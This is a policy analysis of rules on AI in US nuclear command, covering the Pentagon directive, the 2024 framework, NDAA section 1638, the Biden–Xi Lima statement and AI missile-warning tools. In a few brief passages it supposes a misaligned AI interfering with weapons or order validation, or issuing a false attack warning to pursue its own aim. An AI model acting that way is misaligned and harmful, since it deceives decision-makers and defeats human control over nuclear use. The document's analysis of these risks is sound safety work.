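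Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. In the first review, the officials check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement in planning for the weapon as well as in using it, so human judgement may come well before an attack.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It allows weapons that choose and attack their own targets after a person activates them, if the officials approve. Some defensive weapons supervised by an operator need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

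The Pentagon's directive has no special rule for nuclear weapons and does not exempt them. Current American missiles fly to targets that people have chosen, so they do not meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. A nuclear weapon that picked its own targets would meet the definition, but the directive would require a review of it rather than ban it.

Most of the software involved in a launch decision falls outside the directive, which does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". This excludes warning satellites, programs that estimate where missiles will land, and tools that would advise a president. An automatic launch system is harder to classify because Pentagon lawyers could treat it as part of the weapons it fires or as separate command software. Even if they treated it as part of the weapons, the stricter reading, reviewers could not tell from the phrase "appropriate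 levels of human judgment" whether a president's peacetime instructions were enough.

The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency. This makes little difference to launch crews, who are all military, but intelligence agencies help shape what a president believes about an enemy's intentions.

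### The October 2024 memorandum and framework

The Biden administration made a rule for other agencies too, alongside a national security memorandum published on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The nuclear provision is in an accompanying document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), rather than in the memorandum itself. Under the memorandum, the deputies committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials just below cabinet rank, was responsible for issuing the framework.

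The last item on the White House framework's list of prohibited uses of AI forbids agencies to use it "with the intent or purpose" to "[r]emove a human 'in the loop'". The ban applies to actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Most of these words come from the 2022 posture review, but the White House had turned a promise into a prohibition specifically for AI. The framework also applies to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and any other agency that uses AI in a national security system. Stars and Stripes (2024) described the provision as a ban on systems that would automate the use of nuclear weapons. This summary omits the word "informing", which extends the ban to the warning and advice a president receives. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explained that agencies could not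 obtain waivers for prohibited uses.

The condition about intent weakens the ban. If the Pentagon bought software to speed up missile warning, and the warning teams then had so little time that they approved every result, the human check would become a formality. The Pentagon could still say it had obeyed the rule if nobody had meant to remove the check.

Another part of the framework bears more directly on this kind of failure. The White House set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes software whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. A program that assessed a missile attack for the president would seem to qualify. The agency would have to:

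- assess the program's risks and likely failures;
- test it in realistic conditions;
- obtain an independent evaluation where practicable;
- train its operators in its limitations;
- take steps against automation bias.

These duties apply even when a human is in the loop, so they could catch a misleading warning system that the nuclear ban would permit. They are also easier to avoid than the ban. Liang notes that agencies could seek a yearly waiver if the practices would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had 180 days to begin following the practices, until April 2025, three months into the next presidency. The framework also let agencies circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output if they warned readers of this, so such analysis could reach the people advising a president in a crisis.

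In the memorandum, the White House (2024) expected that many tasks across government now done by separate, specialised tools might in future rely partly on a shared, multi-purpose AI system. But in nuclear warning, sharing would work against dual phenomenology. If the same AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could make both sensors appear to confirm an attack.

The framework had the status of an executive rule, so a later president could withdraw it. The deputies committee could also amend it at a meeting, and according to a footnote it created no right enforceable in court. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticised the administration's approach for its lack of transparency and independent oversight. According to Liang, the Republican Party had promised before the election to revoke Biden's main executive order on AI, though some parts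 of the framework seemed likely to survive a change of party.

### Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act

Congress finally legislated through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that authorises defence programmes and sets rules for the Pentagon. In spring 2024, the House Armed Services Committee approved a version of the fiscal 2025 act by 57 votes to 1. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2024), one section of the bill declared it US policy to keep a human in the loop for critical nuclear weapons decisions.

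In July, Markey submitted an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which the Congressional Record (2024) reproduces. The amendment would have made it US policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which left it available for a later vote without adopting it. The amendment used the administration's own wording and left out the spending ban Markey had sought earlier. As a statement of policy, it would have declared what national policy is without forbidding anything or setting a penalty.

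Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise bill on 7 December. Liang (2025) reports in *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* that they had significantly changed the House wording. The House passed the bill by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December 2024. The nuclear AI provision became section 1638, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

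Subsection (a) is a sense of Congress, a statement of opinion with no legal force. In paragraph (1), Congress welcomes the "considered use" of AI, which might make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, and might reduce the risk of collateral damage by making planning more efficient. AI might also improve the modelling of how weapons work, which would support stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains nuclear warheads without test explosions.

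Congress welcomes AI for the *security* of early-warning networks, which could mean defending them against hackers. The paragraph does not mention using AI to judge whether an attack is real, but nothing in the section discourages the Pentagon from doing so.

In paragraph (2), Congress calls for "particular care" so that AI does not increase the risk that the country's most critical strategic assets "can be compromised". This wording fits sabotage or intrusion better than a false report of an attack, which a warning program could produce even if it were secure against outsiders.

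In subsection (b), the statement of policy, Congress declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and names three aspects of those safeguards. One is "the functionality of weapons systems", which presumably means that a weapon works when the president orders it to and not otherwise. Another is "the validation of communications from command authorities", which missile crews do when they check the codes in an order. An AI system that forged an order, or accepted a false one as genuine, would undermine this step.

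The remaining safeguard is the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use must require "positive human actions". A positive human action is a deliberate step that a person must take before a nuclear order can be carried out, such as two officers turning their keys together. A system that sent the order straight to the missiles and fired them would violate the principle, even if the president had personally given the order.

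### Why the statute is weaker and narrower

Section 1638 is weaker than a prohibition because Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise these safeguards and set no consequence if it does. The section does not cut off funding, require tests or oblige the Pentagon to report to Congress. An official who ignored it would be acting against declared national policy but not necessarily breaking the law. The table compares it with the bill and the executive rules.

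| | 2023 bill | Directive 3000.09 | October 2024 framework | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Spending ban; never passed | Executive rule for the Pentagon | Executive rule for national security agencies | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Launch | Barred without human control of targets and timing | Senior review of autonomous weapons | AI must not remove the human | Human actions should remain |
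| Warning and advice | Not covered | Not covered | Covered where "critical to informing" the president | Not covered |
| Who can undo it | Congress | The Pentagon | The White House | Congress |
| Consequence of a breach | Unlawful spending | Internal to the Pentagon | Internal to the government | None stated |

The statute is also narrower than the 2022 wording. The posture review, the House committee's bill and Markey's amendment all used the phrase "in the loop", and the review and the amendment extended it to actions that inform the president's decision. The negotiators kept only "execution". The Pentagon could therefore replace its warning teams with software without violating the principle of positive human action, even if the software reported a false attack and the president ordered a launch in response, as long as crews checked the codes and turned their keys.

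An automatic launch order might pass the same test. Section 1638 protects human actions in executing "decisions by the President". If a president approved a set of responses in peacetime and software later selected one, government lawyers might call the earlier approval the president's decision. Officers on the missile bases would still have to turn their keys, but no human would have decided when to launch. The 2023 bill would have covered this arrangement because it required human control over when the weapons were used.

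In section 1638, Congress was more specific in one respect than the administration had been in the 2022 posture review. The statute mentions both weapon functions and the validation of orders, whereas the review's pledge does not mention faulty weapons or forged orders. A misaligned AI system with access to military networks could try to interfere with the weapons or with the validation of orders, so the statute covers a real danger in the final steps before a launch.

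### The supporters' case

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, made the fullest case for it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The group had led a coalition of former defence officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts, and it said Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs had championed the measure in Congress. Sunny Gandhi, an Encode vice president, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

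Encode argued that the policy lets the military use AI in early warning and communications while leaving the final authorisation to humans. A total ban might have kept out software that could help officers recognise a false alarm. The National Security Commission had also wanted more AI in warning, with humans making the final decision. This division is reasonable if people can check the software's conclusions in the time they have, but section 1638 does not require that.

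The supporters were right that a statute is harder to undo than executive rules. A new president could withdraw the October framework alone, but would need Congress to repeal section 1638. Members of the armed services committees could also quote the section when they questioned a general about a new command system, and American diplomats could show it to other governments. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* described the provision as a policy that Biden and President Xi Jinping had also agreed on that November.

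Some supporters overstated what the text contains. Encode wrote that the measure "ensures" human control. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the failed 2023 bill and does not appear in section 1638. The consultancy ML Strategies, by contrast, found that the act's AI provisions as a whole "do not substantially regulate the use of AI" and mostly promote its adoption.

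The Center for AI Policy saw a large gap in the act, which it thought prepared the country for enemies armed with AI but did too little about American AI that malfunctions. For the following year's act, it asked for explicit testing standards for the systems the Pentagon buys, more research into why targeting software makes its recommendations, and enough in-house experts that the department need not rely on vendors' evaluations. It also wanted the Pentagon to consider whether giving an AI system military objectives makes it more likely to act in its own interests instead of following instructions. Finally, it asked Congress to extend the policy on human control to every strategic decision about escalating a war, since many of these would come before the president considered the options for a nuclear strike.

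## The approach to China and the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

While Congress worked on these laws, the Biden administration was trying to persuade China to make a similar promise. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim in a June 2023 speech. The Deccan Herald reported that he wanted a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop.

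In February 2023 the United States included the 2022 pledge in a draft political declaration on military AI, a non-binding text that it invited other states to endorse, but it dropped the pledge from the November version. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained that many states had welcomed the pledge but that the subject needed much more discussion, and that Washington did not want it to become a "stumbling block". *Too Much Too Soon*, a Lawfare article written soon afterwards, could not establish which states besides China had objected, or why.

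### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, two days after Jenkins gave that explanation, Biden met President Xi Jinping at Woodside, California. The *South China Morning Post* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two would pledge to keep AI out of the control of drones and nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the US government's own summary, which China did not sign, lists only one result on AI, an agreement to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

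In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this a "modest deliverable". He noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one and listed AI with subjects such as counter-narcotics. The presidents did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command, but Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

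The administration then made its request in public on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Dean thought the promise would be especially welcome from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, also the five NPT nuclear-weapon states (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*). China's defence ministry did not immediately respond.

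Fox News quoted Dean as saying of the American commitment that a decision on nuclear use "would only be made by a human being". That is narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 pledge, which also covers the actions that inform the decision and those that carry it out.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May for the talks that their presidents had agreed at Woodside. An American official told reporters beforehand that he expected to discuss "the full range of risks", but would not say whether these included AI in nuclear command (Breaking Defense, 2024). *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists the American participants as the White House and the State and Commerce Departments, and the Chinese participants as the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and four bodies concerned with technology, industry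 and planning. Neither list includes a defence ministry, which suggests that AI in nuclear command was not a priority.

The two delegations had come to discuss different things. The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who helped lead the American team, later said the controls were not open to negotiation at the meeting.

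Accounts conflict on whether anyone in Geneva raised nuclear launch decisions. In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the talks. The claim is in the newspaper's own words. Its quotes on the subject from Chhabra, who had spoken at a conference that day, say only that all countries should accept the American position. *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024), a news agency report in Dawn, says the talks "are not believed to have touched on" nuclear decisions. Neither government's summary of the talks mentioned nuclear weapons. China may therefore have refused through another channel or not answered. Either way, it had not made the promise by the summer of 2024.

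### The Seoul Blueprint

China had another opportunity on 9 and 10 September 2024, when South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Paragraph 5 of the summit's closing document, the Blueprint for Action, calls it "especially crucial" that humans keep control of and stay involved in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024).

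The Blueprint's wording comes from the 2022 joint paper, so it covers warning and advice as well as the launch order. The Blueprint adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, perhaps to reassure states that did not want to appear to accept nuclear arsenals as permanent. It is also weaker, because France, Britain and the United States had promised to maintain human control, whereas the Blueprint invites states, companies and universities to stress that doing so is crucial.

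The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended the summit and 61 of them endorsed the Blueprint. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among the 61. About 30 did not endorse it, including China, which had sent a delegation and taken part in the ministerial discussion. Russia was absent because the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

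China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint is weak evidence about its view of the nuclear clause, because the document has twenty paragraphs on subjects from data governance to legal reviews of weapons, and a government could object to any of them. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) notes that China had endorsed the more modest text of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned that moving "too fast, too soon" could drive many countries away.

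### Why Beijing held back

The fullest explanations come from Americans. Sullivan told The Times that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He thought that Xi and Wang accepted the need to cooperate on AI but felt much less urgency than Washington did. He believed they saw misaligned AI and loss of control as rather abstract because Chinese companies were concentrating on applications rather than on building general human-level intelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubted that the Chinese were as ignorant of those risks as they claimed.

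Lawfare suggested that the way Washington made the offer may have made China less likely to accept it. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop, so China would have gained no new American concession by agreeing. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation.

After Geneva, Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and took a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a foreign ministry summary translated by Geopolitechs. Both positions would make a promise drafted in Washington, London and Paris unattractive to China, though the summary does not connect them to nuclear weapons. China may also have had a military reason for caution. AI could help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines by sorting large amounts of sensor data,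 and The Washington Times reported that Chinese military writers feared this would weaken their country's nuclear forces. A government with that fear might hesitate to restrict its own use of AI before it knew what it would need.

A link between China's reluctance to accept the American proposal and its own no-first-use policy is plausible but unproven. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and in February 2024 it urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty making the same promise to each other. Chinese officials could reasonably have considered this the more important commitment, since it limits when a leader may order a launch and not just who or what may give the order. They may have seen little reason to accept the American proposal while Washington had not accepted theirs. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, reported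 that Jenkins knew of a specific Chinese no-first-use proposal but questioned how the policy fitted with China's nuclear build-up. China had given no substantive reply to American proposals for a crisis hotline and for notifying each other of missile launches. Neither Liang and Kuramitsu nor Torode reported that China had made one promise conditional on the other.

Human control would still be necessary under a no-first-use policy. If a warning system falsely reported an American attack, a Chinese leader could order what he believed was retaliation and so use nuclear weapons first by mistake. When China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, the time needed to put them together gave people a chance to discover an error. The Pentagon expected China to hold many more of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030, which would leave less time to discover one.

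### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima, Peru. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), an NPR report carried by MPR News, China had never made this statement before.

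China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts in English the next morning. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is a long record of Xi's remarks, with the results on AI near the end. A spokesperson added more detail a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

| | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
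|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The presidents "affirmed the need" | The presidents "stressed the need" | The presidents "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI systems | A need to address them | Not mentioned | A need to deal with them |
| AI for military use | To be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | To be developed with a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

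The two governments agreed on the nuclear sentence almost word for word, and the spokesperson's overview also matches the American text on the other two points. The main Chinese readout mentions that the presidents discussed AI and nuclear weapons, but leaves out their call for restraint in other military uses of AI.

The sentence does not mention AI, but all three accounts place it in a passage about AI. The link is closer in the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for Xinhua, where the pledge is the last clause of a sentence about AI governance.

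Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the statement concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". When a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, he replied, according to the White House transcript, that he was not suggesting anyone had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of it. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. When another reporter asked what had changed China's mind since Seoul, he referred the question to Beijing.

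### How far the sentence reaches

The Biden–Xi statement covers fewer actions than the 2022 joint paper or the Seoul Blueprint. It mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform or execute that decision. It also omits the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the American pledge of 2022 includes.

A system that chose by itself to launch would be hard to reconcile with human "control". But the presidents did not specify which human must exercise control, how much time that person needs or what they must be able to check. More than a year later, SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, compared AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States and still found a lack of official clarity.

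The statement's force is political. It has more authority than a ministry's strategy paper because two heads of state made it, but they signed no joint document. They affirmed a "need" instead of promising to act, and neither readout provides for inspections, exchanges of data or further meetings on the subject. The Washington Times had reported in June that American officials hoped to agree with China on a ranking of military AI by risk and to exchange information on how each side tested its systems, but the Lima readouts include nothing of that kind.

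The sentence as written therefore does not cover an AI system that only advises, and neither does Britain's 2022 promise of political control. If a Chinese program wrongly reported an American attack and the leadership ordered a retaliatory strike on its advice, China would still have complied with the statement. The same would be true if the program were misaligned and gave the false warning to further an aim of its own. The Seoul wording, which China had declined two months earlier, would at least have required a person to take part in assessing the attack.

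The statement could be read more broadly to mean that a leader does not control a decision if software has selected everything he knows about it, just as a person tricked into signing a contract has not freely agreed to it. Human control would then require independent sources of information and people able to question the program. This is a sensible account of what control ought to mean, but neither government offered it, and the Seoul drafters evidently thought that the actions informing a decision needed separate mention. The call for prudence in military AI could also apply to warning software, although it sets no requirement that a program could fail to meet.

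Later descriptions often make the agreement sound broader than it was. The Times described an accord to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", which would exclude much of the software used in warning and communications. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who had headed the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that the presidents had agreed AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. The presidents did not mention execution, but Shanahan's version is a better rule than the one in the readouts because it would also protect the crews' part in a launch.

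### A cheap promise or a first step

A year before Lima, Lawfare gave the main reason to think such a promise demands little when it observed that the United States would not have to "give up" anything. Sullivan's remark that nobody was about to hand over control supports this view, as does the lack of any way to check compliance, a weakness the statement shares with the 2022 pledges. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported from Lima for Reuters that it was not clear whether anything further would follow.

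Sullivan defended the statement to reporters in Lima. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and the principle that humans should control the decision was a good place to begin. He later called the statement "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, singled out the statement as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's. In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover called it "a big victory" for Biden.

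The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the first concerns what the governments gave up by making the promise and the second concerns what the promise might lead to. China's long hesitation also complicates the claim that they gave up nothing. If Beijing had seen no drawback, it could have agreed at Woodside. Perhaps it wanted to keep its military options open, or was unwilling to give Washington an easy diplomatic success. If the second explanation is right, China's agreement is better evidence of the state of relations between the two governments in late 2024 than of Chinese nuclear plans.

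Biden had two months left in office, so the statement's value as a starting point depended on the next administration. Asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump's team would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." He advised the incoming officials to continue the dialogue on AI, but told The Times that they had not seemed particularly interested. That changed only in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments. Officials then explored reviving the talks before Trump's visit to China. Two industry sources told the newspaper that by then people in the AI business were advising the White House to seek narrow agreements on specific dangers instead of one sweeping deal, and were citing the nuclear statement as an example.

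## AI decision support in nuclear command since 2024, and the routes it leaves open

While Biden's officials were negotiating with China, American commanders wanted AI in their own nuclear command system. General Anthony Cotton then headed US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations. In October 2024, a few weeks before the Lima meeting, he told a military intelligence conference that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

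TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Cotton's command was already developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". In November, Cotton said he would need a couple of hours to give the president options for carrying out a plan, and he wanted such tools to cut that to a couple of minutes. He also wanted software that sorted intelligence and reported the state of his forces. He said Strategic Command had nothing like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and never would.

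Cotton's example applies when a president asks for a new option in a slow crisis. Under missile attack, the president would choose from the options planners have already prepared in the black book, so a faster planning tool would make little difference.

Air Force and Space Force officers were more specific at a public panel in March 2025. Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said AI had to be part of the next nuclear command system. He wanted it to choose the fastest and safest path for an order from the president to the forces, because signals would travel in many directions and no human operator could tell which of them an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always decide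 whether to use nuclear weapons.

Neuman also said that a human should stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, so a person must make sure that the data is "exactly right". That is hard to reconcile with his plan, in which AI would route messages because a person could not spot the compromised signals.

That month, Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority, in testimony that Shanahan quotes. Admiral Richard Correll took over the command in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll has since listed AI among the technologies changing the threats his command faces.

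Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered indirect integration through adjacent systems "all but certain". His first claim is hard to reconcile with Neuman's remarks six months earlier, unless he meant an approved programme rather than the wishes of senior officers. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one current nuclear use they named was protecting NC3 against cyberattack.

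### What is in service and what is planned

The largest change in American missile warning is a ground system called FORGE, which collects and processes data from the warning satellites. Older ground systems kept much of this data separate. FORGE processes all of it centrally, as Sodders explains in the Space Force article *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* reports that new FORGE software, more automated than the old, entered operational use in September 2025 at a Colorado centre that monitors regional missile events. The Space Force planned to extend the software by early 2027 to the squadron that keeps the continuous national missile watch. ExecutiveBiz cites an official who expected FORGE to be fully functional in 2028.

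Sodders describes FORGE as data processing and does not mention AI. But FORGE puts satellite data, and later radar data, in one place where an AI model could process both.

*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has also retired the last two missile-warning satellites of a type that dates from the 1970s. Hundreds of smaller satellites are to join the newer models. An internal Air Force report from January 2026 warned that this network had software integration problems and that operators might discover "mission-critical defects" only in orbit, according to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. These faults would affect any AI that read the satellites' data, although they are unrelated to AI themselves.

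The clearest case of machine learning in missile warning is a program that filters out false tracks. Space Force crews follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies about five real events a month. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes how the program compares features such as motion, speed and altitude and removes the events it classifies as false. In a study with more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% and discarded no real event. The Space Force planned to accept it for operations by March 2025 but does not appear to have announced doing so.

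In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited bids for a more ambitious tool. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the tool would combine video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and secret intelligence reports. It would issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data, for use in "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that bidders must also provide high-confidence notifications when the data is degraded. This requirement is worrying because poor data should usually lower a system's confidence. The invitation covers space and missile threats in general, not only nuclear attack, and the tool was still a plan in September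 2026.

Software already helps to develop nuclear attack options. The U.S. Air Force's *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network*, a budget document for fiscal 2020, covers the modernisation of a system that develops both these and conventional options. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)* lists a $75.2 million Air Force request for fiscal 2026 for a consolidated programme of nuclear planning and analysis tools. Neither description mentions AI, although tools of the kind Cotton wanted would naturally fit in these systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, AI will probably arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision support.

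Much less is known about Russia and China. Perimeter is still the most relevant Russian system, and there is no public evidence that it uses modern AI. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not, but this is a view about Russia's incentives and doesn't show what Russia has built. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought AI to speed up military decisions and act faster than their opponents. He was speaking of military decisions in general. Liao also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

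### How software could shape a launch decision

A machine with no authority to launch can still influence a launch order by affecting what people see before they give the order. The table lists six ways this can happen and compares each with the joint and American pledges of 2022, which cover steps that inform a decision, and with the Lima sentence and section 1638, which do not.

| What the software does | 2022 wording | Lima sentence | Section 1638 |
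|---|---|---|---|
| Raises or suppresses a warning | Covered: a person must take part in the assessment | Not covered | Not covered |
| Merges data so that one error looks like several confirmations | Partly: a person must take part, but the sources need not be independent | Not covered | Not covered |
| Writes the assessment that leaders read | Only if the assessment counts as "critical" | Not covered | Not covered |
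| Narrows or ranks the options | Covered, but a person may work from a ranked list | Arguable if only one option is left | Not covered |
| Shortens the time for doubt | Not by the pledge of human control; separate promises concern time | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drives a conventional crisis upward | Not covered until leaders consider nuclear use | Not covered | Not covered |

The false-track filter could remove a real launch, which is the opposite of the more familiar danger of a false warning. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the filter, told C4ISRNET that it must not misclassify a "real missile." He said the Space Force needs such a program because more sensitive satellite sensors produce more false tracks, which increases the crews' workload.

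The filter lost no real events in the study, but the test may have included too few to show that it is reliable. If the 100,000 tracks had the same mix as the monthly traffic, only about 80 were real. A filter that loses one real launch in fifty would still have almost a one-in-five chance of losing none of the 80. The developers may have included many more real events, which would make the result stronger.

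Filtering out a real launch would not by itself cause a nuclear strike, and American submarines would survive to retaliate. But a filter that removed some tracks and kept others could mislead the warning teams about the size or direction of an attack. The 2022 wording requires a person to take part in judging the warning, but it does not require anyone to see the tracks that the filter removed.

### When two alarms are really one

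Merging data is useful when the sources are independent. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, one of FORGE's managers, told Sodders that operators may get a detection from a satellite and then compare it with ground radar data. This practice, called dual phenomenology, loses much of its value if one AI model interprets both sensors.

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. Two independent sensors each detect 99% of attacks and each give a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without one. An alarm from one sensor is then 990 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, because 99% divided by 0.1% is 990. After one alarm, the odds of an attack shorten from 9,999 to 1 against to roughly 10 to 1 against, a chance of about 9%. An alarm from the second sensor multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 98 to 1 in favour, a chance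 of about 99%.

Now suppose one model interprets both sensors, with the same error rates, so that the two alarms always sound together. The second alarm adds no information, so the chance stays at 9%. The table shows the number of cases over 100 million such periods.

| | Two independent sensors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacks that set off both alarms | 9,801 | 9,900 |
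| Periods without an attack | 99,990,000 | 99,990,000 |
| False alarms on both | About 100 | 99,990 |
| Chance that two alarms mean an attack | About 99% | About 9% |

In both cases, the officer's screen shows a satellite alarm and a radar alarm. Neither the officer nor the president could tell from the screen that the second alarm had not confirmed the first.

This matters even if the sensors share only some of their errors. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared fault, two alarms would imply about a 49% chance of attack, compared with about 90% if only a hundredth did. A warning system could therefore pass most tests of its separate parts and still give far weaker confirmation than its users believed.

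The 2022 wording deals with this badly, because an officer who studied the screen and reported high confidence would have been involved in the action and, in any ordinary sense, in control of it. The joint paper and the American review both include a promise that a human will take part, but not that the human will have two independent sources.

### Assessments that leaders read

Leaders have a view of how likely an attack is before any sensor detects a launch, and much of the information behind that view comes from outside the nuclear command system. Strategic Command, for instance, relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Shanahan argues that large language models may therefore pose a more immediate risk than AI inside NC3. Federal agencies were already trying them out, and he judged them too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. An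 analyst might use one to summarise reports for an unrelated purpose, and another analyst might later copy the summary into a paper for nuclear planners without saying where it came from.

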